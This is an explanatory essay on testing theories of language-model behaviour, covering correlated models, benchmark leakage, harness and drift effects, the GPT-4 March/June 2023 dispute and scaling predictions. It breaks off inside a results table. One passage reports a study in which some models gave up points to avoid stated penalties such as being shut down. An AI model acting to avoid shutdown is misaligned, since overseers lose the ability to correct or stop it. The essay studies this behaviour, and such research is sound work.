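# Testing theories of AI model behaviour on independent data when the models keep changing

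## What it takes to test a theory of AI behaviour

Large language models are computer programs that generate text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers do not specify a model's behaviour line by line, so researchers study it largely from the outside. They give the model questions or tasks, record what it does and look for regularities.

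A theory of AI behaviour describes regularities in how models behave, including in cases no one has yet observed. It may be an equation, such as a curve relating a model's test score to the computing power used to train it, or a verbal claim, such as that models flatter users because training rewarded flattery. If a theory of either kind matches the observations it was built from, that is only weak evidence for it. Testing it takes new observations, which are hard to get because only a few companies make the most capable ("frontier") models, they make them in similar ways, and they keep replacing old versions with new ones.

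### Prediction and explanation

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes two uses of statistics that researchers in many fields confuse. They can use statistics to explain, by proposing a cause and checking it against data, or to predict, by finding any rule that gives accurate values for new cases, even if the rule leaves out the cause.

Theories of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user regardless of merit, show that predicting a behaviour and explaining it can be separate achievements. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models about choices with no right answer, such as renting or buying a home, and compared a neutral question with one that ended in "right?". Within each developer's line of models, the tag went from raising agreement to lowering it over successive generations, and two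 models released during the study followed the same trend. The trend doesn't identify the cause, because release date changes together with a model's size, tier and training recipe, as Parikh points out, and any of these could be responsible. Another theory might attribute sycophancy to human raters who rewarded agreeable answers during training. That explanation may be correct, but we can't use it to predict a figure for the next release unless we also know what the developer has changed in training.

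There is a statistical reason why a wrong rule can beat a right one. Write f̂ for a rule estimated from a sample, and Y for the outcome of a new case. Shmueli gives the expected squared error of the prediction as

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the scatter that would remain even if the rule were perfect. Bias is the error from using a rule of the wrong form, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the rule on a limited sample. A correct causal theory has no bias, but if it has many quantities to estimate, it may still predict worse than a crude straight line because twenty models are too few to estimate them accurately. So forecasting success does not establish a cause, and a causal theory that forecasts badly on a small sample may still be correct. As Shmueli also notes, forecasts have the practical advantage that anyone can see whether they were accurate, whereas an explanation is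 hard to contradict.

### A ladder of tests

The weakest test compares a theory with the data used to build it. A poor fit is enough to reject the theory, but a good fit is weak evidence for it, because an equation with enough adjustable parameters can fit the noise in any data set, which statisticians call overfitting.

A researcher can also test a theory on held-out items, by setting some of the test questions aside, fitting the theory on the rest and predicting how the same models will answer the reserved questions. In machine learning the usual procedure splits the data into three parts, and Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, stress that the researcher may use the final part only once. Someone who looks at the result, adjusts the theory and tries again has in effect fitted the theory to the test. Done properly, the procedure rules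 out overfitting to particular questions, but it cannot show that the theory holds for other kinds of questions, because the reserved questions come from the same source as the rest.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) show how much that matters in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They took seven standard problems from experimental economics, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another. For each problem, they wrote many versions with identical payoffs but different wording. They used some of the versions to fit a rule that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs alone, then tested the rule on a version they had left out. It often predicted choices in that version less accurately than a rule fitted directly to it. Most of the models were small or are now old, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better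 than the others, so the size of the loss may well differ for current systems, but the warning about held-out questions still applies.

A harder test is to hold out whole models. If a theory built on some models predicts the behaviour of others, it describes more than the quirks of a few systems. *MULAN*, an earlier study, had concluded that facts which change over time, such as who holds an office, are generally easier to overwrite with new information than other facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) checked this claim on three sizes of Google's Gemma models and found it true of the middle size but false of the smallest and largest. Most of the other trends it examined did carry over. Tests of this kind still have a weakness, because the held-out models already exist. Their scores may be public, and the researcher, who may have used them for months, chooses which ones to hold out.

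A prospective test closes that gap by using a model released only after the researcher has fixed the prediction. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration, a public and dated record of hypothesis and method, guards against later adjustment only if the data do not exist when the researcher commits. Once a company has released a model, anyone can query it, revise the analysis and query it again, which is impossible before release.

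Even so, a later release can seem to confirm a theory because of a flaw in the test, if the same person gives it the same test. Parikh gave two later releases the same twenty choices in the same wording as their predecessors, so a flaw in the questions would have affected all of them alike. The strongest test therefore uses later models, other investigators and other instruments, so that a theory's success does not depend on one researcher's choices. Other investigators might, for example, define the outcome differently. In a social media example from Hofman and colleagues, which uses one data set and one method, predicting whether a post will receive at least ten re-posts gives an accuracy close to 100%, while predicting the number of re-posts accounts for about 35% of the variation. Both are defensible ways to ask whether the spread of a post is predictable.

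Only this last test supplies fully independent data, meaning data that did not shape the theory and do not share sources of error with the data that did. Held-out data did not shape the theory either, but they may well share those sources of error.

### Why independent data are scarce

There are many AI models, but they are not fully independent of one another. The software-version tracker endoflife.date lists seven OpenAI releases between 26 October and 19 November 2026, but some of them handle images or speech, and two, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, appeared on the same day. The 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study came from only four providers. Different companies also train on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their models tend to make the same mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models.

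Test questions also leak into training data. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is usually on the public internet, where companies collect training text. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair 500 real faults in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests of one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's repair or details of the problem text word for word. OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later reported that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on that benchmark's public tasks in eight months. Better engineering or exposure to the tasks could produce such a rise, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

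The clearest recent evidence of leaked test questions concerns base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the investigators gave a base model a few solved examples and one question, let it answer, and then let it keep writing. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model went on to produce the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. When the investigators marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. That penalty is severe, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided. The check also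 misses milder exposure. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic training data can still contain an answer after a developer has removed every exact copy of the question.

Leakage raises the scores of later releases for a reason that is not part of the theory, so it can make a forecast of rapid progress look right and a forecast of a plateau look wrong when neither has been tested fairly. Writing new questions avoids the leak but gives up the exact comparison with older models. Parikh advises running fresh questions alongside the frozen ones.

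Another difficulty is that most frontier developers keep their training data and their models' weights (the numbers set by training) private. Outsiders can still test forecasts of what a closed model will do, but explanations are harder to test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on model evaluation that researchers can feasibly infer how training data or architecture support an ability only with openly accessible models.

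Finally, companies retire models, after which a second team usually cannot repeat a measurement on them. Companies offer snapshots, which are releases that stay fixed under a dated name, so that customers can rely on stable behaviour, but they eventually withdraw these too. A model that has reached the "shutdown" stage at OpenAI no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's user forum, relays a list of snapshots due to close on 23 July 2026, including one dated March 2025, about sixteen months earlier. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models public, and counts "limitations on research" among the drawbacks of retiring them. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models, and it left Opus 3 open to paying users, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't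 stop humanizing its AI models* describes that access as an exception.

### Why twenty models may count as two

Suppose that a theory predicts the behaviour of 20 models and that it is right on average. How much evidence is that? If the 20 results were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result and n the number of models. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. We can then ask how many independent models would give an average of the same precision:

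n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. People in one household resemble one another, so a pollster learns less from interviewing all of them than from interviewing the same number of people from different households. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and n_eff is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. A thousand of them would provide as much information as 1.998 independent models.

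The value 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent models on a language task. Repeated ratings from one model add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), increasing the number of ratings from the most repetitive model from ten to twenty raised their worth from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings. The relevant ρ also depends on the question. For a test of a theory, it is the correlation between the theory's prediction errors across models, and two models may make the same arithmetic mistakes but respond differently to flattery.

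The formula assumes that all pairs of models have the same correlation, but in Kohli's panel the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli repeated the calculation with a method that drops the assumption and got nearly the same answer, which is reassuring for that panel but may not hold for others. An invented example shows how the assumption can hide the importance of which models are chosen. Suppose 20 models with equal variances fall into four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within families and 0.2 between them. Their average is worth about 2.8 independent models. Adding a sixth member to one family leaves the figure at about 2.8, while adding the first member of a fifth family raises it to 2.9. A researcher who can add only one more model should therefore look for an unrelated one. The same lesson is familiar in climate science, where rival models share code.

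### A changed object or a changed instrument

A theory may fail on new data because it is wrong, because the model has changed, or because the method of measuring the model has changed. Published comparisons often mix changes in the model with changes in measurement.

A company can change a model openly, by releasing a new version, or quietly, by altering a service that keeps its name. Researchers call the quiet kind of change drift. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models judge pseudo-science, recorded a case in the autumn of 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI made an unannounced update to its model Grok between the study's first two rounds of questions. The questionnaire included a sound scientific statement and a false one as controls. In every round, every model rated the sound statement between 95 and 100 on average and the false one between 0 and 5. Steady ratings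 on the controls make it less likely that a faulty questionnaire caused a shift in the other answers.

The instrument is everything that turns behaviour into a number, namely the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness. The harness is the software around a model that supplies the task, runs the model's tools and determines when the run ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. In the first harness, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another. A reader who mistook the two Opus scores for those of two releases would see a large advance, though the model was the same. The effect varies between benchmarks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a coefficient measuring how well rankings from different harnesses agreed was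 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain.

Results also depend on which tasks are used and how they are scored. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that drawing 1,000-question tests from a common pool under different sampling rules changed the models' rankings significantly in more than half of the comparisons. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 difficult tasks it examined. Many of these faults were checks that reject correct fixes, so repairing the checks could raise scores without any change in the models. Software errors can also distort scores. *Position* (2026) reports that a mismatch between two parts of its testing program had recorded every script failure as a success.

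Separating the effect of a changed model from the effect of a changed instrument takes four measurements, with the old and new models each tested on the old and new instruments. Comparing the instruments on one fixed snapshot shows the effect of the instrument, and comparing the models under one instrument shows the difference between the models. Measuring a single model with both instruments and applying the difference to all the others fails when a change of harness helps some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues mention a case where adding a search tool reversed the order of two models. Even all four measurements can mislead if the questions have leaked to the new model, because they then test its memory, and only fresh questions of the same kind would expose this. The four measurements also require access to the old snapshot. If nobody ran the new instrument on it before the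 company shut it down, outsiders can no longer make that measurement.

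## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: what had changed?

By the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, believed it had become worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, published test results that seemed to confirm this. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June. The researchers later revised their paper, comparing the same two versions of GPT-4 on a test with more numbers, and reported a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%.

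### The design and the results

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two snapshots of GPT-4 and two of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, dated March and June 2023. OpenAI offered all four at the time, so the researchers could put the same questions to each. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to a low value of 0.1. The first edition of the paper covered four tasks and the revised edition eight. GPT-4's results on seven of the eight were:

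| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several look-ups | exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code | ran and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

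On the remaining task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4's accuracy rose by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's performance often changed in the opposite direction to GPT-4's. On the prime-number task, for instance, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while GPT-4's fell.

Two runs of the same snapshot also give different answers, because the choice of words is partly random. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Running the March version again changed 2.8% of its answers and running the June version again changed 7.0%, whereas 27% of the answers differed between March and June. So the releases did behave differently, and the dispute was about whether the model had lost an ability or only changed how it answered.

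### Primes, easy composites and hard composites

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied to the first edition in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A program would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime".

To see whether GPT-4 was doing something of the kind, Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes and fell between 1,000 and 20,000, the same range as the original numbers. They left out any with a factor below 30 so that shortcuts such as looking at the last digit would not work. The March version answered "prime" almost every time, and the June version answered "not prime" almost every time. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had not lost the ability to tell whether a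 number is prime, because neither version had it, and that only the default answer had changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that OpenAI's later training data might have contained fewer primes and more composites.

Chen and colleagues also added 500 composites in their revision, but they drew them at random from all the composites in the range, and most of those are easy. About 67% of them end in an even digit or a 5, and only about 5% have no factor below 30. Half of the numbers in the revised test are prime, so if the results on the primes stayed the same, the accuracy on the composites follows from the overall accuracy:

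March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8%

The June figure agrees with the paper's own breakdown, in which correctly labelled composites make up 49.9% of all the numbers tested. Put together, the three kinds of number give this picture:

| Kind of number | March version correct | June version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
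| Composites with no factor below 30 | almost none | almost all |

The March version was therefore not answering "prime" to everything. It got about 70% of the random composites right, which is close to the share recognisable as composite from the last digit. This match is only suggestive, because the totals do not show which composites it got right, but it fits the examples that Chen and colleagues describe. In those, it correctly labelled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 but wrongly stated that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder.

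The size of the fall in accuracy depends almost entirely on which numbers are tested. It is about 95 points on primes alone and 33 points when half of the numbers are random composites. If that half were hard composites instead, both versions would score about 50% and there would be almost no fall.

### The missing steps

Chen and colleagues instead explained the fall by a change in how the model responded to chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to think step by step before answering. The March version followed the instruction, in replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version's replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of a bare "[No]". Adding the instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

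Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version skipped the steps, but they doubted that the March version's steps amounted to a calculation. Both sides cite the same reply, about the number 19,997. The March version listed the primes it would have to try as divisors, stated that none of them divided 19,997 and concluded that the number was prime, without showing any of the divisions. Chen and colleagues read eight such replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model had only imitated the procedure, although they accept that the line between imitating it and carrying it out is unclear.

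The task of counting happy numbers is better evidence that the March version had some real ability. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so a habit of answering yes or no could not raise its score. The March version got 27.0% right without the step-by-step instruction and 83.6% with it. The June version usually answered that the interval held exactly one happy number, and it got 35.2%. If giving the same answer every time scores only about a third, the March version must have gained something from writing out its steps.

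The June version had stopped doing something useful. It may have lost the ability, or it may have kept it and needed a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the second possibility because a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning mostly shapes how it responds. In lecture slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still held that there was no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts would bring it out. But they accept that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, so their general argument does not settle this case. A direct test would be to find a wording that makes the June version write out its steps, and then compare its score on happy numbers with 83.6%. A similar score would mean that the ability had survived. Failing to find such a wording would prove less,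 because one might still exist.

### Code and instructions

The result on code depended on formatting. Chen and colleagues took 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a website for programming practice, asked for the code only, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's. The June version had wrapped its programs in marks that display code neatly on a web page but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. In the revised edition, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. The March version stayed at 52% and the June version rose to 70%. The difference, 26 problems against 35, could be due to chance, but it shows no decline in programming ability.

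Formatting could also lower the older version's score. In the task that needed several look-ups, GPT-4 worked inside a program that required replies in a fixed format. The March version scored 1.2% at least partly because its replies did not fit that format. In one case it had found the right answer, but the program returned an error.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues propose that many of these changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with a new set of tasks. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. This drop is less serious than it looks, since the June version did put its answer in brackets but failed because it capitalised the first letter. A more substantial result came from telling the model not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" when it answered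 sensitive questions, where compliance fell from 74% to 19%. On three simple formatting instructions given one at a time, accuracy changed by at most four points between versions, but when the researchers combined two of them, it fell by 24 points for one pair and 9.2 for another.

This theory has better support than the claim that GPT-4 had lost its mathematical ability. But Chen and colleagues tested it with new questions on the same two snapshots that had suggested it, and found no consistent change in GPT-3.5. Testing whether it applies to later updates would require later releases. The researchers claimed less than many of their readers did. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the paper did not accuse OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

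### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were comparing because OpenAI had dated them. When a company changes a service without notice, researchers first have to detect the change. They could do this by running a long test every day, but that would be expensive.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them. Some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These values wobble even when the model stays the same, because the company processes requests in batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore send a one-letter prompt, "x", many times in each of two periods. For each token i they average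 the log probability over each period, giving ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ, and then take the mean difference over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

To test whether S is larger than random variation would explain, they pool the responses, repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate S each time. If very few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, they conclude that the service has changed.

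Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.915. A repeated test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method may not be more accurate. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, however, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $332. The researchers then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking services from the provider Fireworks, and eleven in a combined 13.0 years at Chutes.

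*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. Only 23% of the services the study could access through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The paper reports that the method costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and describes a trial on 131 services from 34 providers. The method works because a very low temperature magnifies small differences between token scores. If two tokens' scores differ by 0.01, a model choosing between them picks the higher one about 50.2% of the time at a temperature of 1, but more than 99.99% of the time at 0.001. A tiny change in the model that reverses the order of the scores will then switch nearly all of its replies from one token to the other.

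With either method, a researcher can find out that data from before and after a certain date should not be pooled, but not how behaviour changed or why. The cause may be a new model, a new instruction from the company or just different hardware.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding how behaviour has changed. The researchers give two models the same prompts and split the prompts into two sets. A language model reads replies to one set, typically 20 pairs, and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then scores how well each reply to the other set fits that description, without being told which model wrote the reply. The researchers accept the description if these scores separate the two models better than chance would, after correcting for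 the number of descriptions they tried.

To check the method, they instructed a model to adopt each of 36 known personas. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the persona. They also applied the method to open models that had been altered in specific ways. In one model, ten facts had been edited, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The method found that this model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, a change few people would have thought to write a benchmark for. Another model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions of its changes passed. On prompts that asked it to complete statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 did, so the method can miss a change if the prompts do not bring it out.

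Pope and colleagues did not try the method on successive commercial releases, where nobody outside the company knows what has changed. The method also would not have settled the dispute over GPT-4 if it had used the prompts from the first edition. Those prompts asked only about primes, a flaw that became clear only when composites were tested. The held-out questions would have had the same flaw, so a description such as "the June version is worse at recognising primes" would have passed easily.

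### After a model is withdrawn

Narayanan and Kapoor could test both snapshots on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered them in July 2023. Chen and colleagues had also published their prompts and the replies. Saved replies are enough to settle some disagreements, such as whether the code was correct once the extra formatting was removed. But if the objection is that the researchers asked the wrong questions, someone has to ask the old model new ones.

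A later study of AI preferences ran into this problem before it was finished. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which the option worth the most points also carried a stated penalty, such as being shut down or having less computing power. In one variant, a lower-scoring option offered free time instead. Some models gave up points as the stated penalty or reward grew. This might reflect a preference, or it might have been a way to keep earning points in later rounds. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told the models that this was the final round. By then Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 had been deprecated, so the researchers could not include them.

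The loss of Opus 3 mattered most. In the first experiment, it had responded only to the offer of free time. Mikaelson and colleagues cite that response as a sign that something other than strategy was involved, but they could not run the test they had designed to check this on Opus 3. Gemini Pro 1.5 had shown no significant effect in any scenario, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed one in all six. Without the older model, they could not compare the two generations in the second experiment.

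In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. The more recent OpenAI snapshot mentioned earlier lasted roughly sixteen months, but even that can be too short for a study and the response to it. The weights that Anthropic keeps would allow a new test years later, but only Anthropic's staff could run it unless the company reopened access.

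## Sudden or smooth gains: scaling predictions tested on later models

The dispute over GPT-4 concerned two versions of one model. Theories of scaling cover models in general, including ones not yet built, so each new release can test them. These theories relate a model's performance to its scale, which researchers usually measure by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used in training.

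Training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, falls smoothly as compute grows. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that this curve holds over more than seven orders of magnitude. But scores on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing as models grew, then rose steeply. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what causes these jumps and whether anyone could predict them from smaller models.

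### Three accounts of a sudden jump

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

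The same paper describes an explanation that a later model overturned. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, but scored well above chance once Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the redesign was not necessary.

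Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed another explanation in 2023: the jumps come from nonlinear or discontinuous scoring rules, not from a fundamental change in larger models (as summarised in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du et al., 2024). Suppose an answer is five symbols long and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

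Wei and colleagues considered this possibility in 2022 and thought it was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. For six tasks, they measured how much probability models gave to the correct answer. This improved even among small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. Both sides therefore agree that something improves smoothly even when scores jump, but whether that helps to forecast the jump remains an open question.

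A third view is that researchers had measured too few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that a steep but continuous curve looks like a step when it is drawn from only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

These accounts lead to different predictions about the next model. If Wei and colleagues are right, its score may jump on a task that every model so far has failed, and the jump can't be predicted from smaller models' scores. If the scoring rule causes the jump, a finer measure will show the new model only somewhat ahead of the previous one. If the problem was a shortage of models, a new model of intermediate ability will score somewhere in the gap, and a researcher could have calculated where in advance. Ruan and colleagues tried to calculate such scores.

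### Why compute alone is a poor guide

Later models have undermined the theory that an ability appears at a fixed amount of compute. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. They suggested that broad knowledge might require passing that threshold. Ruan and colleagues list a later Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, that scored 39% after training with 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a fortieth of the supposed threshold. Wei and colleagues had noted that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. Leaked test questions may also have raised the model's score.

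Two models in the same list used nearly equal compute, but Microsoft's phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU and Pythia-12B, an open research model, scored 26%. Microsoft trained phi-2 partly on text written by other models, and the estimate of its compute leaves out the compute used to produce that text. A curve that relates compute to scores across all developers will underestimate one model in such a pair and overestimate the other.

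A researcher can avoid this by fitting a separate curve to each family, a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes. But most families have only three to five members. Ruan and colleagues tried fitting separate curves to two of the larger families, Qwen1.5 and OPT. For both families, this method predicted performance accurately on one task but failed on another.

### Predicting one score from others

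Ruan and colleagues compare models within a family by compute, and models from different families by their scores on standard tests. Their method has four steps.

They first collected the results of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). All 77 were base models, not yet trained as assistants. The results form a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model.

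Then they reduced the eight scores to a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so eight scores contain much less than eight separate pieces of information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, so it resembles general ability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming. If Sₘ is the list of component values for model m, its score on benchmark i is approximately

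Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

where γᵢ holds the weights for that benchmark, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The third step relates the components to compute within a family f:

Sₘ ≈ θ_f log(Cₘ) + ν_f

Cₘ is the training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families. Ten times as much compute raises the first component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family, but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. In each of the 12 families plotted, a straight line accounts for at least 94% of the variation in the first component, although the line for Llama 2 is fitted to only three models. The second component is less regular, and in some families it hardly changes with compute.

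Finally, they relate the components to the score Yₘ on the task they want to predict:

Yₘ ≈ σ(β · Sₘ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises steeply and levels off near 1. The theory's central claim is that the constants β and α are the same for every family. Developers may differ in how much ability they get from their compute, but two models with the same components should get the same score on the new task, whoever made them.

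The following invented example works through the steps with two benchmarks and one component. Let the component be S = 0.6A + 0.8B, where A and B are the benchmark scores written as fractions.

| Model | A | B | S | Target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10²² FLOPs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4.7% |
| Medium, 10²³ FLOPs, same family | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 11.9% |
| New, different family, compute unknown | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | ? |

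Applying the inverse sigmoid to the two known scores on the target task gives −3 and −2. An increase of 0.2 in S therefore adds 1, so the new model, whose S is another 0.4 higher, reaches 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the predicted score is 50%. A straight line through the two raw scores would have predicted about 26%. In the first family, ten times the compute adds 0.2 to S, so that family would need about 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the new model. Ruan and colleagues convert all their models in this way into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match them.

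When all the known scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, a small change in one of them can change the prediction a lot. If the medium model had scored 10% instead of 11.9%, the same calculation would have predicted 36% for the new model. Fitting the curve to dozens of models only reduces this problem, and if every known model scores exactly at chance, the curve has no slope to extend. Ruan and colleagues could often predict the rise from models only slightly above chance. They note that their prediction may be more uncertain for a set of questions in Persian, where few of the weaker models scored above chance.

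### The held-out models and the later ones

For the first test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 of their 77 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs), then predicted the scores of the other 30. For comparison, they also fitted an S-shaped curve that used only compute. The tasks included GSM8K, prompted in three ways, and four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, taken from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

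Ruan and colleagues report the mean squared error of each prediction. The table gives its square root, which is a typical error in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
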